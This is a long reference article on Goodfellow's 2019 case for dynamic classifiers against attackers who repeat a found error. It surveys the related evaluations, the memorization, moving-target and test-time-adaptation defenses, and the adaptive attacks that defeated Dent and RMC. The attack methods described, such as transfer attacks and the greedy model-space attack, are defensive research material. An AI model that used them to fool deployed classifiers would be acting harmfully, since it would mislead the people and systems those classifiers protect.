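# Goodfellow's proposal for dynamic models against correlated attacks

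## What Goodfellow proposed in 2019

A dynamic model is a machine learning model whose answer to a given input changes while the model is in use. Ian Goodfellow, then a researcher at Google Brain, proposed such models in March 2019 as a defense against correlated attacks, in which the attacker's inputs depend on one another. For example, an attacker who finds an input that the model gets wrong can send it again. Most classifiers of the time had no defense against this because engineers froze them after training, so the same input always got the same answer.

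Goodfellow claimed that any fixed model will fail against such an attacker unless it makes no errors. He counted a model that answers at random as fixed if its probabilities stay the same. He also thought that most research on attacks had not measured this kind of failure.

### Adversarial examples and the i.i.d. assumption

Machine learning normally relies on the assumption that all training and test examples are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."). That is, one draw does not influence the next, and every example comes from the same source, with the same mix of easy and odd cases. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a keynote lecture, Goodfellow (2018) says that models reached human-level scores on several benchmarks under these conditions around 2013. Before then, he notes, few researchers were interested in inputs designed to fool a model, because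 models made plenty of mistakes on ordinary inputs.

Late in 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, including Goodfellow, showed that changes too small to see could make a good classifier consistently wrong about an image. They used the model's gradients, which measure how the output shifts as each pixel changes, to change an image so that the model would assign it to a class they chose. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks earlier that year. Goodfellow coined the name "adversarial examples" and has since come to prefer a broader definition, which covers any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the attack fails. One of his own examples is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material".

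An attacker making these inputs may know the model in full (a white-box attack) or see only its answers (a black-box attack). Attackers can also make them without using the model at all, because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model tends to fool another. Goodfellow's keynote included an experiment in which Yanpei Liu and colleagues built images to fool four networks at once and then tested them on a fifth. The fifth network classified between 0 and 6 percent of the images correctly, depending on which of the five they had left out.

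Adversarial training has held up better than any other defense. During training, an attack algorithm keeps producing altered images to fool the current version of the model, and the model learns to label those correctly too. Goodfellow's 2014 version used a quick approximation of the worst alteration, and attacks that used more computation broke it. Later versions trained against stronger attacks and did much better, but only against the type of alteration used in training. They also tend to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow worked through an example from 2018 in which the best available defense on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, was better than no defense only if at least about 7 percent of inputs were adversarial.

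Anyone who wants to score such a defense needs correct labels for the altered images, and human labelers are slow and expensive. The usual way out is to start from a test image with a known label and allow only changes so limited that the label must still hold. Writing $f$ for the model, $x$ for the image, $y$ for its label, $\delta$ for the change and $\varepsilon$ for the largest change allowed, the standard measure of error is

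$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\right]$$

The term in braces is 1 if the model errs and 0 otherwise. The maximum represents the attacker's choice of change to an image, since one successful change is enough to count as an error on that image. The expectation is an average over randomly drawn images. The metric is called "expectimax" because it combines an expectation with a maximum. Most papers report robust accuracy, which is one minus this error.

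The formula relaxes the assumption that inputs are identically distributed, because altered images come from a different distribution than clean ones, but it still assumes that inputs are independent. The attacker has to work on whichever image comes next, and the measure doesn't count reuse of an image that succeeded before. A model with a robust accuracy of 90 percent scores well on this measure, yet an attacker who can choose the inputs can draw all of them from the remaining 10 percent.

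Goodfellow had helped establish the limited-change game, but by 2018 he was calling it a toy, useful for basic research and irrelevant to most practical security. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which he co-wrote, calculates how few of the possible images the game covers. If an image is 229 by 229 pixels and each pixel may change by up to 16 brightness steps in either direction, a typical limit, then each pixel can take at most 32 of its 256 values. The share of all possible images that lies near a given test image is therefore at most one eighth raised to the power of 52,441, the number of pixels. Including the neighborhoods of all 40,152 test images hardly changes that share.

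The rules of AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* excluded the kind of dynamic model that Goodfellow was about to propose. Every classifier had to be deterministic and "stateless", meaning it could keep no memory from one image to the next. The organizers also counted any legitimate input that a model declined to classify as a success for the attacker.

### The paper and its two attackers

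Goodfellow posted his paper on 14 March 2019. He is its only author, and he offers an argument, some arithmetic and a toy defense that remembers every input and refuses repeats, but no experiments. The header of the PDF reads "Published as a conference paper at ICLR 2019", ICLR being one of the main machine learning conferences. This appears to be wrong. ML Anthology's *ICLR 2019* lists the conference's 502 papers and Goodfellow's is not among them. What ICLR does have on record is an invited talk at a workshop on safe machine learning, Goodfellow's *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples* (2019). The likeliest explanation is a dull one: the conference's LaTeX template prints that header on any manuscript that its author marks as final. (Goodfellow also gave an invited talk to the main conference that year, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), but that was a general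 survey.)

The paper illustrates the threat with two examples. In the first, a face recognition system controls a guarded door, and an intruder gets in only if the system mistakes them for someone with access. Trying one disguise after another in front of the guard risks arrest, but an intruder who has a copy of the model can test disguises at home and arrive with one that works. If the model at the door is fixed, it will give the same answer as the copy. Even an imperfect copy may be enough, because adversarial examples transfer between models.

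The second situation is a detector of fake media on a site that accepts anonymous uploads. A forger loses almost nothing when an upload is rejected, so they can upload variants until one passes, and that variant will keep passing. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ian Goodfellow*, he added that a fooled detector may be worse than none, because a fake it has cleared is more credible than one nobody checked.

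Goodfellow hoped for a defense in which an attacker starts with full knowledge of the model and then loses that knowledge, because the model updates itself in ways the attacker cannot predict. This would help more at the door than on the upload site. An intruder with last month's copy of the model would have to guess again in front of the guard, but the forger tests fakes on the live detector and doesn't rely on an old copy. Changing the detector may stop a successful fake from working again, but if the forged video has already spread, the forger might not need to reuse it.

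### From the keynote to the workshop

Goodfellow had presented the idea about a year before the paper, in a keynote at an IEEE workshop on deep learning and security on 24 May 2018. One of his first slides split the i.i.d. assumption in two. Under "not independent" he put an attacker who searches for a single mistake and then sends it at every opportunity, which he named the "test set attack". Near the end he argued that security research needs some goals of its own, beyond making models more accurate. He said that if two models make equally many errors, the better one for security is the one whose mistakes are harder to find or less valuable to an attacker, or the one that is less prone to transfer.

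In the same list, Goodfellow also favored a "stochastic" model, which chooses its answer partly at random and so does not make the same mistake every time. By March 2019 he had changed his mind and was grouping stochastic models with the other fixed ones, as a "sitting duck". An attacker only needs to find an input that has a good chance of fooling such a model and submit it repeatedly.

Goodfellow did not think that dynamic behavior alone would be enough. In the paper, he compares a defense to a logical "AND", in which performance under attack stays near zero if any component is missing. A researcher could therefore add dynamic behavior to a model, measure no benefit, and still have added something necessary. This also makes the proposal hard to refute by experiment, since a later defense may fail because it lacks some other component.

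Goodfellow names some measures likely to accompany dynamic behavior. One is abstention, or declining to classify an input. If a model moves its decision boundary (the line between classes) very far, it will misclassify ordinary inputs, so it has little room to be unpredictable near the boundary and might do better to give no answer there. Another is active learning, in which the system asks a human to label suspicious inputs, because a memory of past inputs can flag a repeat but cannot supply its correct label. He also suggests limiting how many queries each user may make, so that attackers do not find errors faster than updates remove them.

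In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, released in April 2019, Goodfellow discussed the proposal only in the last minutes. Asked which problem excited him most, he chose security against adversaries, and he singled out models that change every time they make a prediction as solutions. He also said that he had once taken adversarial examples as a sign of something wrong with machine learning in particular, as opposed to human perception, but now saw them more as a security liability.

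The workshop talk followed on 6 May in New Orleans. The call for papers, SafeML ICLR 2019, gave his subject as "adversarial examples and alignment". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Krakovna, one of the organizers, reports in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) that about 100 people attended and that Goodfellow argued for dynamic defenses and for considering attackers who are not confined to small changes. Panelists thought that work on adversarial robustness could contribute to alignment, since a system that games its reward can be thought of as finding adversarial examples for the reward function. But Krakovna also records a warning that solutions to near-term problems might not carry over to long-term ones.

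### A contest that never opened

Goodfellow saw a contest he had helped design as a testing ground for dynamic defenses, and he expected that winning it would require them. Brown and Olsson (2018) had announced the contest in September 2018 in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. The task was to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any image, including photographs, composites and 3D renderings, as long as every human judge agreed on which of the two it showed. The model could answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, and a single confident error would defeat it. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules described by Brown and colleagues required correct answers on 80 percent of a private set of clean images. Half of the prize money would go to the first defense that survived for 90 days.

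Under these rules, a dynamic model could have made the first successful attack harder, but preventing repeats would not have helped, because a single error lost the game. Attackers were to receive the complete source code and trained weights, but each team could submit no more than 10 images a day. They could therefore practice without limit on their own copy, and against a fixed model they would need only one live attempt. A model that drifted away from its published copy would have forced each team to spend its roughly 900 attempts over the 90 days on guesses, assuming that the organizers let an entry keep changing after submission.

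The warm-up round used prepared attacks that made two kinds of small pixel changes or rotated and shifted the image. Brown and colleagues admitted that this round would be easy to beat for the wrong reasons, and they demonstrated this with a "defense" that added a little random noise to each image and rounded the model's output to 0 or 1. It completely stopped both pixel attacks. One of them moves along the decision boundary, and the noise shifted the boundary from one run to the next, so the attack could no longer follow it. The "defense" blocked two search methods without making the classifier any better at telling birds from bicycles, which is a troubling precedent for defenses that rely on a moving boundary.

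Serious entries took over a year to clear the warm-up. An ordinary image classifier from Google Brain scored 1.6 and 4 percent accuracy on the two pixel attacks, according to the scoreboard that Brown, Carlini and colleagues kept in the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* repository. On 14 December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100 percent on everything and was allowed to abstain on a fifth of the images. Its label, "LLR_ADV_TRAIN", suggests adversarial training, and so a fixed model. The organizers wrote that they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest.

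There is no sign that they ever did. Good First Issue's repository listing, *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, lists the code under Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and gives its last change as 17 September 2020. The one competition that might have tested a dynamic model against well-informed attackers who could choose any input therefore produced no result.

Researchers have debated Goodfellow's proposal and tested it piecemeal. Some, including Justin Gilmer and his coauthors, would rather make models err less often, but researchers disagree about whether that could ever be enough against an attacker who needs only one error. They also disagree about whether changing the model hinders an attacker who knows how it changes. A system could instead leave the model unchanged and store earlier queries, but this helps only if attackers cannot disguise a repeated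 input as a new one.

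## Can a fixed model survive an attacker who repeats one error?

Goodfellow's main opponents on this question were his own coauthors. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that research on defenses had become disconnected from real security concerns. Nearly all of the papers they looked at, more than fifty, used the limited-change game. Yet they could not find a convincing example of a real product or service where an attacker would need an imperceptible change. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, and a pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the picture because viewers will tolerate it.

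They used the test set attack as a basic check on defenses. In their version, the attacker submits unaltered, ordinary examples and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Every defense they surveyed was vulnerable because each made some errors on ordinary data. They also cited 11 papers whose defenses made more of these errors than an undefended model. As a rule, they assumed that anything that raises ordinary error makes a system less secure. Under this rule, researchers who want to give up accuracy for robustness should explain why a particular real system can tolerate the lost accuracy.

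Simple attacks work. Twitter users fooled the phone app "Not Hotdog" with everyday objects such as a granola bar. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defense of the time for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken with attacks limited to small changes. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, and the model made an error after a median of six tries.

They advised starting from a real system and a realistic attacker, in which case the best fix might be outside the classifier. A social network, for example, could ban users the first time they upload a prohibited image and let other users report whatever the classifier misses. This is a good answer to Goodfellow's worry about repetition, since a site can handle repeats without a new kind of model. But it also partly supports his position, because if the site blocks an image after users report it, the system as a whole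 changes in response to its errors even though the classifier stays fixed.

In a section of the same paper, Goodfellow disagreed with his coauthors' claim that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors fill a larger volume of the space of possible inputs. He replied that volume is usually irrelevant. He argued, as he had in his keynote, that it matters more how easily attackers can find errors, repeat them and transfer them to other models. His example was the quick attack from his 2014 paper, which computes a single altered image from each original. Those images take up no volume, but most undefended models misclassify them.

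Gilmer and colleagues themselves cite earlier work, by Gilmer and others, that counts against relying on low error rates. On a synthetic dataset, a powerful attacker could reliably find errors even when the model got fewer than one in 100 million ordinary examples wrong.

### What repetition does to the error rate

A model that gets 2 percent of ordinary examples wrong will also get about 2 percent wrong if the attacker only draws examples at random. An attacker who repeats the first error, as in the version of the attack from Goodfellow's 2018 keynote, raises the error rate far above 2 percent.

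Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked through the numbers for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Let $r$ be the model's error rate on ordinary examples and $m$ the number of queries the attacker can make. If $r = 0.02$, the attacker needs $1/r = 50$ tries on average to find an error. If $m$ is 10,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, the remaining 9,950 queries all produce errors as well. Counting the first error, that makes 99.51 percent. His general formula for the error rate under attack leaves the first error out:

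$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

For any $r$ above zero, this approaches 1 as $m$ grows, so a fixed model that stays in use long enough will be wrong on almost every query the attacker makes. Adversarial training doesn't help, because it rarely lowers $r$.

Goodfellow calculated that holding the error rate under attack to 5 percent would require an $r$ of roughly $10^{-4}$. He thought this was impossible for many tasks because some inputs are too ambiguous for even the best possible classifier. This claim is weaker than his calculation, because a model could abstain on ambiguous inputs, and the bird-or-bicycle contest did not count images on which the human judges disagreed.

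But an $r$ of $10^{-4}$ would not be nearly low enough anyway. Goodfellow's formula assumes that every attacker waits exactly $1/r$ queries for the first error. At $r = 10^{-4}$ that wait uses up all 10,000 queries, and the formula gives an error rate of zero, when in practice a lucky attacker would find an error much sooner. The exact expectation is easy to derive (this calculation, and the figures that follow from it, are this reference's own). Query number $n$ produces an error if the attacker has found one by then, which has probability $1-(1-r)^n$. Averaging over all $m$ queries gives

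$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r}] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{n=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-r)^n\right] = 1 - \frac{(1-r)\left(1-(1-r)^m\right)}{rm}$$

The attacker's average success rate is still 99.51 percent at $r = 0.02$. It is about 37 percent at $r = 10^{-4}$ and falls to 5 percent only when $r$ is about $10^{-5}$. The correction strengthens Goodfellow's point, because a fixed model has to make a tenth as many errors as he thought. The 5 percent average is also a little misleading, since about nine attackers in ten would find no error and the tenth would succeed on roughly half of their queries.

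### Random answers and refusals

In Goodfellow's notation, a model is fixed if $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of answer $y$ to input $x$, never changes during use. A model can be dynamic either because its weights change or because its memory of earlier inputs affects its answers, so a classifier with frozen weights can be dynamic. A system that picks one of several frozen networks at random for each query is still fixed, because its overall probabilities never change.

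Adding randomness to a fixed model makes it harder to attack, because an error may not recur. The attacker has to track how often each input fools the model and decide when to stop looking for a better one. But if the model's most likely answer to some input is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most one half, so an attacker who keeps submitting that input will cause an error at least half the time. To keep the error rate down to 50 percent, the defender would have to make the model choose between the right and wrong answers with equal probability on just the inputs it gets wrong. A defender who could identify those inputs would do better to have the model abstain on them.

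Randomness can weaken a defense against an attacker who needs only one success. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a randomized model has a 90 percent chance of classifying an input correctly, its chance of doing so ten times in a row is only 35 percent. A model that reuses the same random numbers gives the same answer all ten times, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating the input.

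Lucas and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 using randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The defense was less robust with fresh noise than with reused noise in every case, even with the 100 copies its inventors had used. But the attacker in this comparison could only resubmit one input. An attacker free to try others would still find the errors of the version with reused noise.

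Randomness may also make errors harder to find. Lucas and colleagues tested another defense, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to clean it up. Against a standard attack limited to small changes, its robust accuracy was 88 percent with fresh noise and 67 percent with one reused noise pattern. Alternating between three patterns closed the gap.

Abstention doesn't solve the problem either if the rule for abstaining is fixed. It only lowers $r$, which now includes only wrong answers, not refusals. A rule that caught nine errors in ten would cut $r$ from 0.02 to 0.002, so the attacker would need about 500 tries to find an error instead of 50. If the attacker then repeated that error, the model would still be wrong on about 95 percent of 10,000 queries.

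### The memorization defense

Goodfellow's toy defense abstains on repeated images. An attacker can submit 10,000 different images, of which the model will get about 200 wrong, or waste queries on repeats. Either way, the expected rate of wrong answers is at most $r$.

The table gives the expected number of wrong answers in 10,000 queries on a ten-class task when the attacker uses whichever of these strategies works best.

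| Model | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed, $r = 0.02$ | 9,951 |
| Fixed, $r = 0.01$ | 9,901 |
| Fixed, abstains on nine errors in ten | 9,501 |
| Fixed, best possible randomness | about 5,000 |
| Memorization, answers repeats at random | about 9,000 |
| Memorization, abstains on repeats, $r = 0.02$ | about 200 |
| Memorization, abstains on repeats, $r = 0.01$ | about 100 |

These figures suggest that the two approaches in the dispute with Gilmer and colleagues complement each other, since lowering the error rate helps much more when the model also has a memory. Halving the error rate of a fixed model prevents only 50 of the 9,951 wrong answers, but halving it in a model that refuses repeats halves the damage.

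The memory works only if the model can abstain, however. For systems that have to answer every query, Goodfellow suggests that the model could respond to a repeat by picking one of the $k$ classes at random. That guess is wrong $(k-1)/k$ of the time, or 90 percent with ten classes, which is worse than the best fixed randomized model. The attacker doesn't even have to find an error first, since resubmitting any image triggers the random guess.

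Random answers do help against a targeted attacker, who needs the model to give one particular wrong answer, because each repeat then succeeds only $1/k$ of the time. Such attackers also have a harder search. Goodfellow roughly estimates that they should divide $r$ by $k$, so they need about 500 tries on CIFAR-10 instead of 50. In speech recognition, where every possible sentence counts as a class, he thinks the attack isn't very effective even against an undefended model.

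Goodfellow acknowledged several ways the defense fails. It can refuse honest users who submit the same input. If two people receive the same legitimate email and both ask a spam filter about it, the filter will refuse the second request. Benchmarks don't reveal this problem because their test images are almost all different. Malicious users could also cause refusals by submitting an input before the people who need an answer to it. The defense also fails when an attacker adds a little noise to a known error so that it no longer matches the stored copy.

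The defense fails most seriously against a white-box attacker, who can collect 10,000 different errors on a private copy of the model and then submit each one once, getting a wrong answer every time. At $r = 0.02$, the attacker would have to screen about 500,000 ordinary images to find that many errors, or far fewer with an attack algorithm. The private copy never goes out of date, because the memory doesn't change how the model classifies a new input. The defense therefore gets no closer to Goodfellow's hope of making an attacker's knowledge go stale, which he called "white fading to black box".

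Goodfellow proved only that, if the attacker sees just the model's answers and repeats exact copies, and if refusing repeats does little harm, one very simple dynamic defense will eventually outperform every fixed model that makes any errors. A very accurate fixed model can do better over a short deployment, but to stay under 200 wrong answers in 10,000 queries against this attacker, it would need an error rate of about four in a million. All of the defense's benefit comes from remembering inputs and refusing repeats, so the example gives no evidence that moving the decision boundary helps.

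### Stronger defenses in theory

Theorists have since found dynamic defenses that do better than memorization, at least for simple classifiers. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, also started by observing that an attacker can repeat any error. They concluded that a defense needs both abstention and access to the unlabeled inputs it has to classify.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm trains a classifier in the usual way, then waits for a whole batch of inputs. It searches for an alternative classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no more such alternatives. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the correct classifier belongs to the class the algorithm searches, so the algorithm will catch an error that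 fills much of the batch.

This works even if the attacker knows the first classifier and submits a different error every time, which would defeat the memorization defense. The guarantee depends on the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. With 10,000 training examples and a batch of 10,000, the bound for $d = 1$ is about 5 percent, both for wrong answers and for ordinary inputs rejected by mistake. The drawback is having to wait for a full batch, which may suit a daily check for offensive images but not a guard at a door, who needs an answer at once.

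*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting where inputs arrive one at a time. An attacker can insert any number of inputs among the ordinary ones, and the model receives the true label after each. The scoring resembles that of the memorization defense, in that abstaining counts as an error on ordinary inputs but not on the attacker's.

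Suppose a model must learn a cutoff on a line and answer every query. An attacker could keep submitting points from the stretch where the cutoff might still lie and cause an error each time. A model that can abstain answers only when a mistake would rule out a large share of the remaining possibilities. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves the bound for such models. If the model knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it makes at most about $32d$ mistakes in 10,000 queries and abstains on no more than two ordinary inputs in expectation. Its mistakes grow with the logarithm of the number of queries, whereas a fixed model's errors grow in proportion to the number of queries.

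A model that doesn't know this distribution has to trade mistakes against wrongful abstentions. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, proved that, over $T$ queries and for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, an attacker can force on the order of either $T^{\alpha}$ mistakes or $T^{1-\alpha}$ wrongful abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues' algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best possible tradeoff, but only against attackers who choose all of their inputs in advance. The test set attacker waits for an error before repeating it, so this result doesn't apply to them. There is a guarantee against attackers who adapt for some classes, including linear classifiers, but it includes a factor of $\log^5 T$. That factor is about 66,000 when $T$ is 10,000, so the guarantee is no use for a deployment of that length.

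Neural networks are far from meeting these conditions. Their VC dimensions can run into the millions, which makes a limit of $32d$ mistakes far higher than the number of queries. The model also needs to receive the true labels. In Blanchard and colleagues' motivating example, a processor guesses which branch of a program will run next and gets the answer a moment later. But a site that hosts a forged video might wait days for a fact-checker, and a guard who lets in an intruder may never find out.

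## Does changing the model stop an informed attacker?

An attacker's private copy of the model stays accurate under the memorization defense, but it would go out of date if the model kept changing. Security engineers use the term "moving-target defense" for repeatedly changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated. For example, the computers on a network can keep switching addresses so that attacks reach the wrong machine.

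An informed attacker also knows how the model changes and can run the same process independently. Any remaining protection has to come from something the attacker can't reproduce, usually random numbers that the defender draws in secret.

### Pools of models

Moving-target defenses for image classifiers are older than Goodfellow's paper. In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) trained several networks on the same task and picked one at random to classify each image. They set the odds of picking each network by modeling a game in which the attacker learns those odds and then chooses the best attack. The attacker also knew every network and had prepared one attack for each.

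On handwritten digits, with every image under attack, the three networks in the pool had error rates of 88 to 98 percent when used alone. The pool's error rate was about 70 percent, or 76 percent if it chose each network equally often. On ImageNet, a pool of six networks classified 42 percent of the attacked images correctly, compared with about 20 percent for most of its members. But choosing at random can also be worse than using a single network. When Sengupta and colleagues used adversarially trained networks, choosing among them with equal odds gave an error rate of about 24 percent, compared with 20 percent for the best single network.

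This pool is still a fixed model in Goodfellow's sense. An input's success rate is the total probability of the networks it fools, which is $j/n$ if it fools $j$ of $n$ equally likely networks. That rate stays the same however often the attacker sends the input. The digit pool used one of its networks for two-thirds of the images, so an input that fooled only that network would work two times in three. The prepared attacks also targeted one network each. An attacker who knows the whole pool can look for images that fool all its networks at once, as Liu and colleagues did with their four networks.

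In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) propose a defense called fMTD, with driver-assistance systems in mind. Carmakers usually install the same network in every car, so an attacker who extracts it from one car can design a road-sign sticker that fools them all. With fMTD, each car makes new networks when its computer is idle, by adding random noise to the weights of the factory network and retraining it on the original training images. The car then takes a majority vote among, say, 20 of these networks, and if they disagree it can ask the driver to read the sign. Goodfellow similarly suggested asking a human about suspicious inputs, although Song and colleagues don't cite his paper.

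The attacker has the factory network, the training images and a full description of the defense, but not the random numbers. Images that always fooled the factory network fooled a single new network about 7 percent of the time on digits and road signs, and 17 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. When 20 networks voted, the defense stopped up to 98 percent of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and road signs.

These results probably overstate how well the defense works. Song and colleagues mostly used the faintest alterations that would fool the factory network, and they found that stronger ones transferred more often. They also built every attack on the factory network alone. Since their attacker has the training images and knows how the networks are trained, a more determined one could train 20 networks and look for images that fool most of them. And until a car replaces its networks, a sticker that changes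 the result of the vote once will keep changing it on that car.

Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, cite Goodfellow and aim to stop attackers from making a model repeat its errors. Their system, which extends a 2021 version by Amich and Eshete, keeps ten networks in service and replaces all ten after 1,000 queries. To make each network, it adds noise to the weights of a base network and retrains it on shifted or rotated copies of the training images. Some of the ten also get adversarial training. The 2021 version returns the answer with the highest confidence among the networks. The 2022 version first checks whether an image looks unlike the training data and, if so, uses only the adversarially trained networks.

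The 2022 version classified 45 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a strong attack, compared with 1 percent for a single adversarially trained network. It was also more accurate on ordinary images, at 83 percent compared with 75. However, the attacker had access only to the base network, which is not one of the ten in service. The 45 percent figure therefore shows how well an attack on a related model transfers, and is little evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who makes their own pool.

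Amich and colleagues also tested repetition directly by attacking the first pool using only its answers, then sending the successful images to the next four pools. About 87 percent of these images stopped working on digits, but only 21 percent did on CIFAR-10. It is not very surprising that old attacks can still work, since every pool descends from the same base network and the same training images. Within a pool, repetition isn't a problem for the attacker, because the rule for choosing a network involves no chance and a repeated image gets the same answer until the pool expires.

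### How often would the model have to change?

Suppose that a model gets 2 percent of ordinary examples wrong, and that the defender regularly replaces it with a new one that is equally accurate. If old errors never fool the new model, the attacker has to start searching again after each replacement. The expected error rate then follows from the exact formula for the test set attack, with the number of queries per model in place of the length of the deployment. (This calculation and the table below are this reference's own.)

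Replacing the model every 1,000 queries, as Morphence does, would hardly help, because the error rate would still be about 95 percent. Replacing it every 50 queries lowers the rate to 38 percent, and every 10 queries to 10 percent.

In practice, some old errors will transfer to a new model. An attacker can save these errors and try them one by one on each new model until one works. If each saved error has the same independent chance of fooling the new model, the formula still holds, with that chance in place of the 2 percent. The last two columns use the transfer rates from Amich and colleagues' repetition test. Those rates come from deliberately altered images, and ordinary errors may transfer more or less often.

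| Queries before replacement | No transfer | 13% transfer (digits) | 79% transfer (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 38% | 87% | over 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 97% |
| 1 | 2% | 13% | 79% |

If successive models are as similar as Morphence's CIFAR-10 pools, the attacker would still succeed 79 percent of the time even with a new model for every query. Frequent replacement is worthwhile only if the new models make different mistakes.

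It also takes a lot of computing time. Song and colleagues' system took 45 minutes to make 20 small road-sign networks on a computer designed for vehicles. At that speed, replacing a single network every 10 queries would take more than 37 hours of training for each 10,000 queries. Morphence trains its pools in advance and keeps a stock of them, but it still can't use them faster than it makes them. *Sardino* (2022) describes a faster method for cars and drones, in which one network generates the others, so the system can renew its pool on the move.

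Goodfellow's proposed limit on queries would have a similar effect to frequent model replacement and use far fewer resources. An attacker who can make only 10 queries before the next replacement is in the same position as one who faces a new model every 10 queries. But an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit.

### Models that adapt to their inputs

A defender can update the model on the unlabeled inputs it receives instead of replacing it, which is called test-time adaptation. In *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) built such a defense, called Dent ("defensive entropy minimization"). They cite Goodfellow as a supporter of dynamic defenses who "does not develop a specific defense", which is fair if we don't count his toy example.

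Entropy measures how unsure a prediction is. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy of its prediction is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy of a model's predictions is zero when the model puts all of its probability on one class, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. When a batch of images arrives, Dent lowers this entropy by adjusting a small set of parameters that scale and shift the signals inside the network. It repeats this for up to a few dozen steps before classifying the images. A stronger version, Dent+, fits separate parameters to each image and needs only six steps. After each batch, Dent returns to the original parameters.

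Wang and colleagues expected this to work for two reasons. An attack pushes an image across a decision boundary, while minimizing entropy moves predictions away from boundaries. Dent also has the "last move" because it updates the model after the altered image arrives, and the attacker has to choose the alteration using the model as it was before the update.

Wang and colleagues tested Dent+ on a CIFAR-10 network that Yair Carmon and colleagues had trained adversarially with extra unlabeled images. Dent+ raised the network's robust accuracy from 59.5 to 82.3 percent against AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks for testing fixed models. Wang's group also tried two attacks designed for Dent, one that prepared images against the original network and one that hid a single altered image among 15 ordinary ones. Dent still helped against both.

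Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, found that nearly all of this gain came from the choice of attack. ("Transduction" here means learning from the same inputs the model has to classify.) In their tests on 1,000 images, the Carmon model had a robust accuracy of 57.3 percent on its own and 80.1 percent with Dent under AutoAttack. An attack that searched for confident errors reduced the accuracy with Dent to 58.4 percent. Across seven adversarially trained models, Dent's effect against the strongest attack ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4.

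Chen and colleagues succeeded with a simple attack. They altered images to fool the original network, without taking Dent's updates into account, and then submitted them. Wang and colleagues had tried the same approach, but with AutoAttack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that this difference matters because once AutoAttack has found an error, it doesn't try to make the model more confident in it. If an image is only just misclassified, a small update may be enough to correct the classification. If the model is already confident in the wrong answer, minimizing entropy has little effect and may even reinforce the error. Updating the model after the attacker submits an image therefore gives the defender very little advantage if the update is this predictable.

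Chen and colleagues needed a more elaborate attack against another defense, runtime masking and cleansing (RMC). For each new image, RMC finds the most similar images in a training set that includes adversarial examples and retrains the model on them before making a prediction. It keeps the changes for the next image, so unlike Dent, it is dynamic in Goodfellow's sense.

Their "greedy model space attack" relies on transfer because the attacker can't see the defender's final model. The attacker alters the images to fool the current model, then runs a private copy of the defense on them to get an updated model. In the next round, the attacker looks for alterations that fool both the old and the updated model, and each later round adds another model. After several rounds, the attacker keeps the most effective images, hoping that images which fool many versions of the model will also fool the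 defender's final version.

On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary underlying network, RMC's robust accuracy was 94 percent under AutoAttack and 8 percent under the new attack. With an adversarially trained network, it was about 40 percent, lower than the 44 percent the network scored without RMC. The attacker had no access to the defender's updated weights or random numbers. These results are evidence against Goodfellow's hope that an attacker's knowledge would become outdated as the model updated itself, at least for updates like RMC's.

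### What these tests leave out

None of this shows how adaptive models cope with an attacker who repeats an error. Robust accuracy doesn't count repeats, and Wang and colleagues say that their attacker "cannot choose the inputs". Chen and colleagues tested RMC on 1,000 randomly drawn images, so they didn't measure whether an old error would work again either.

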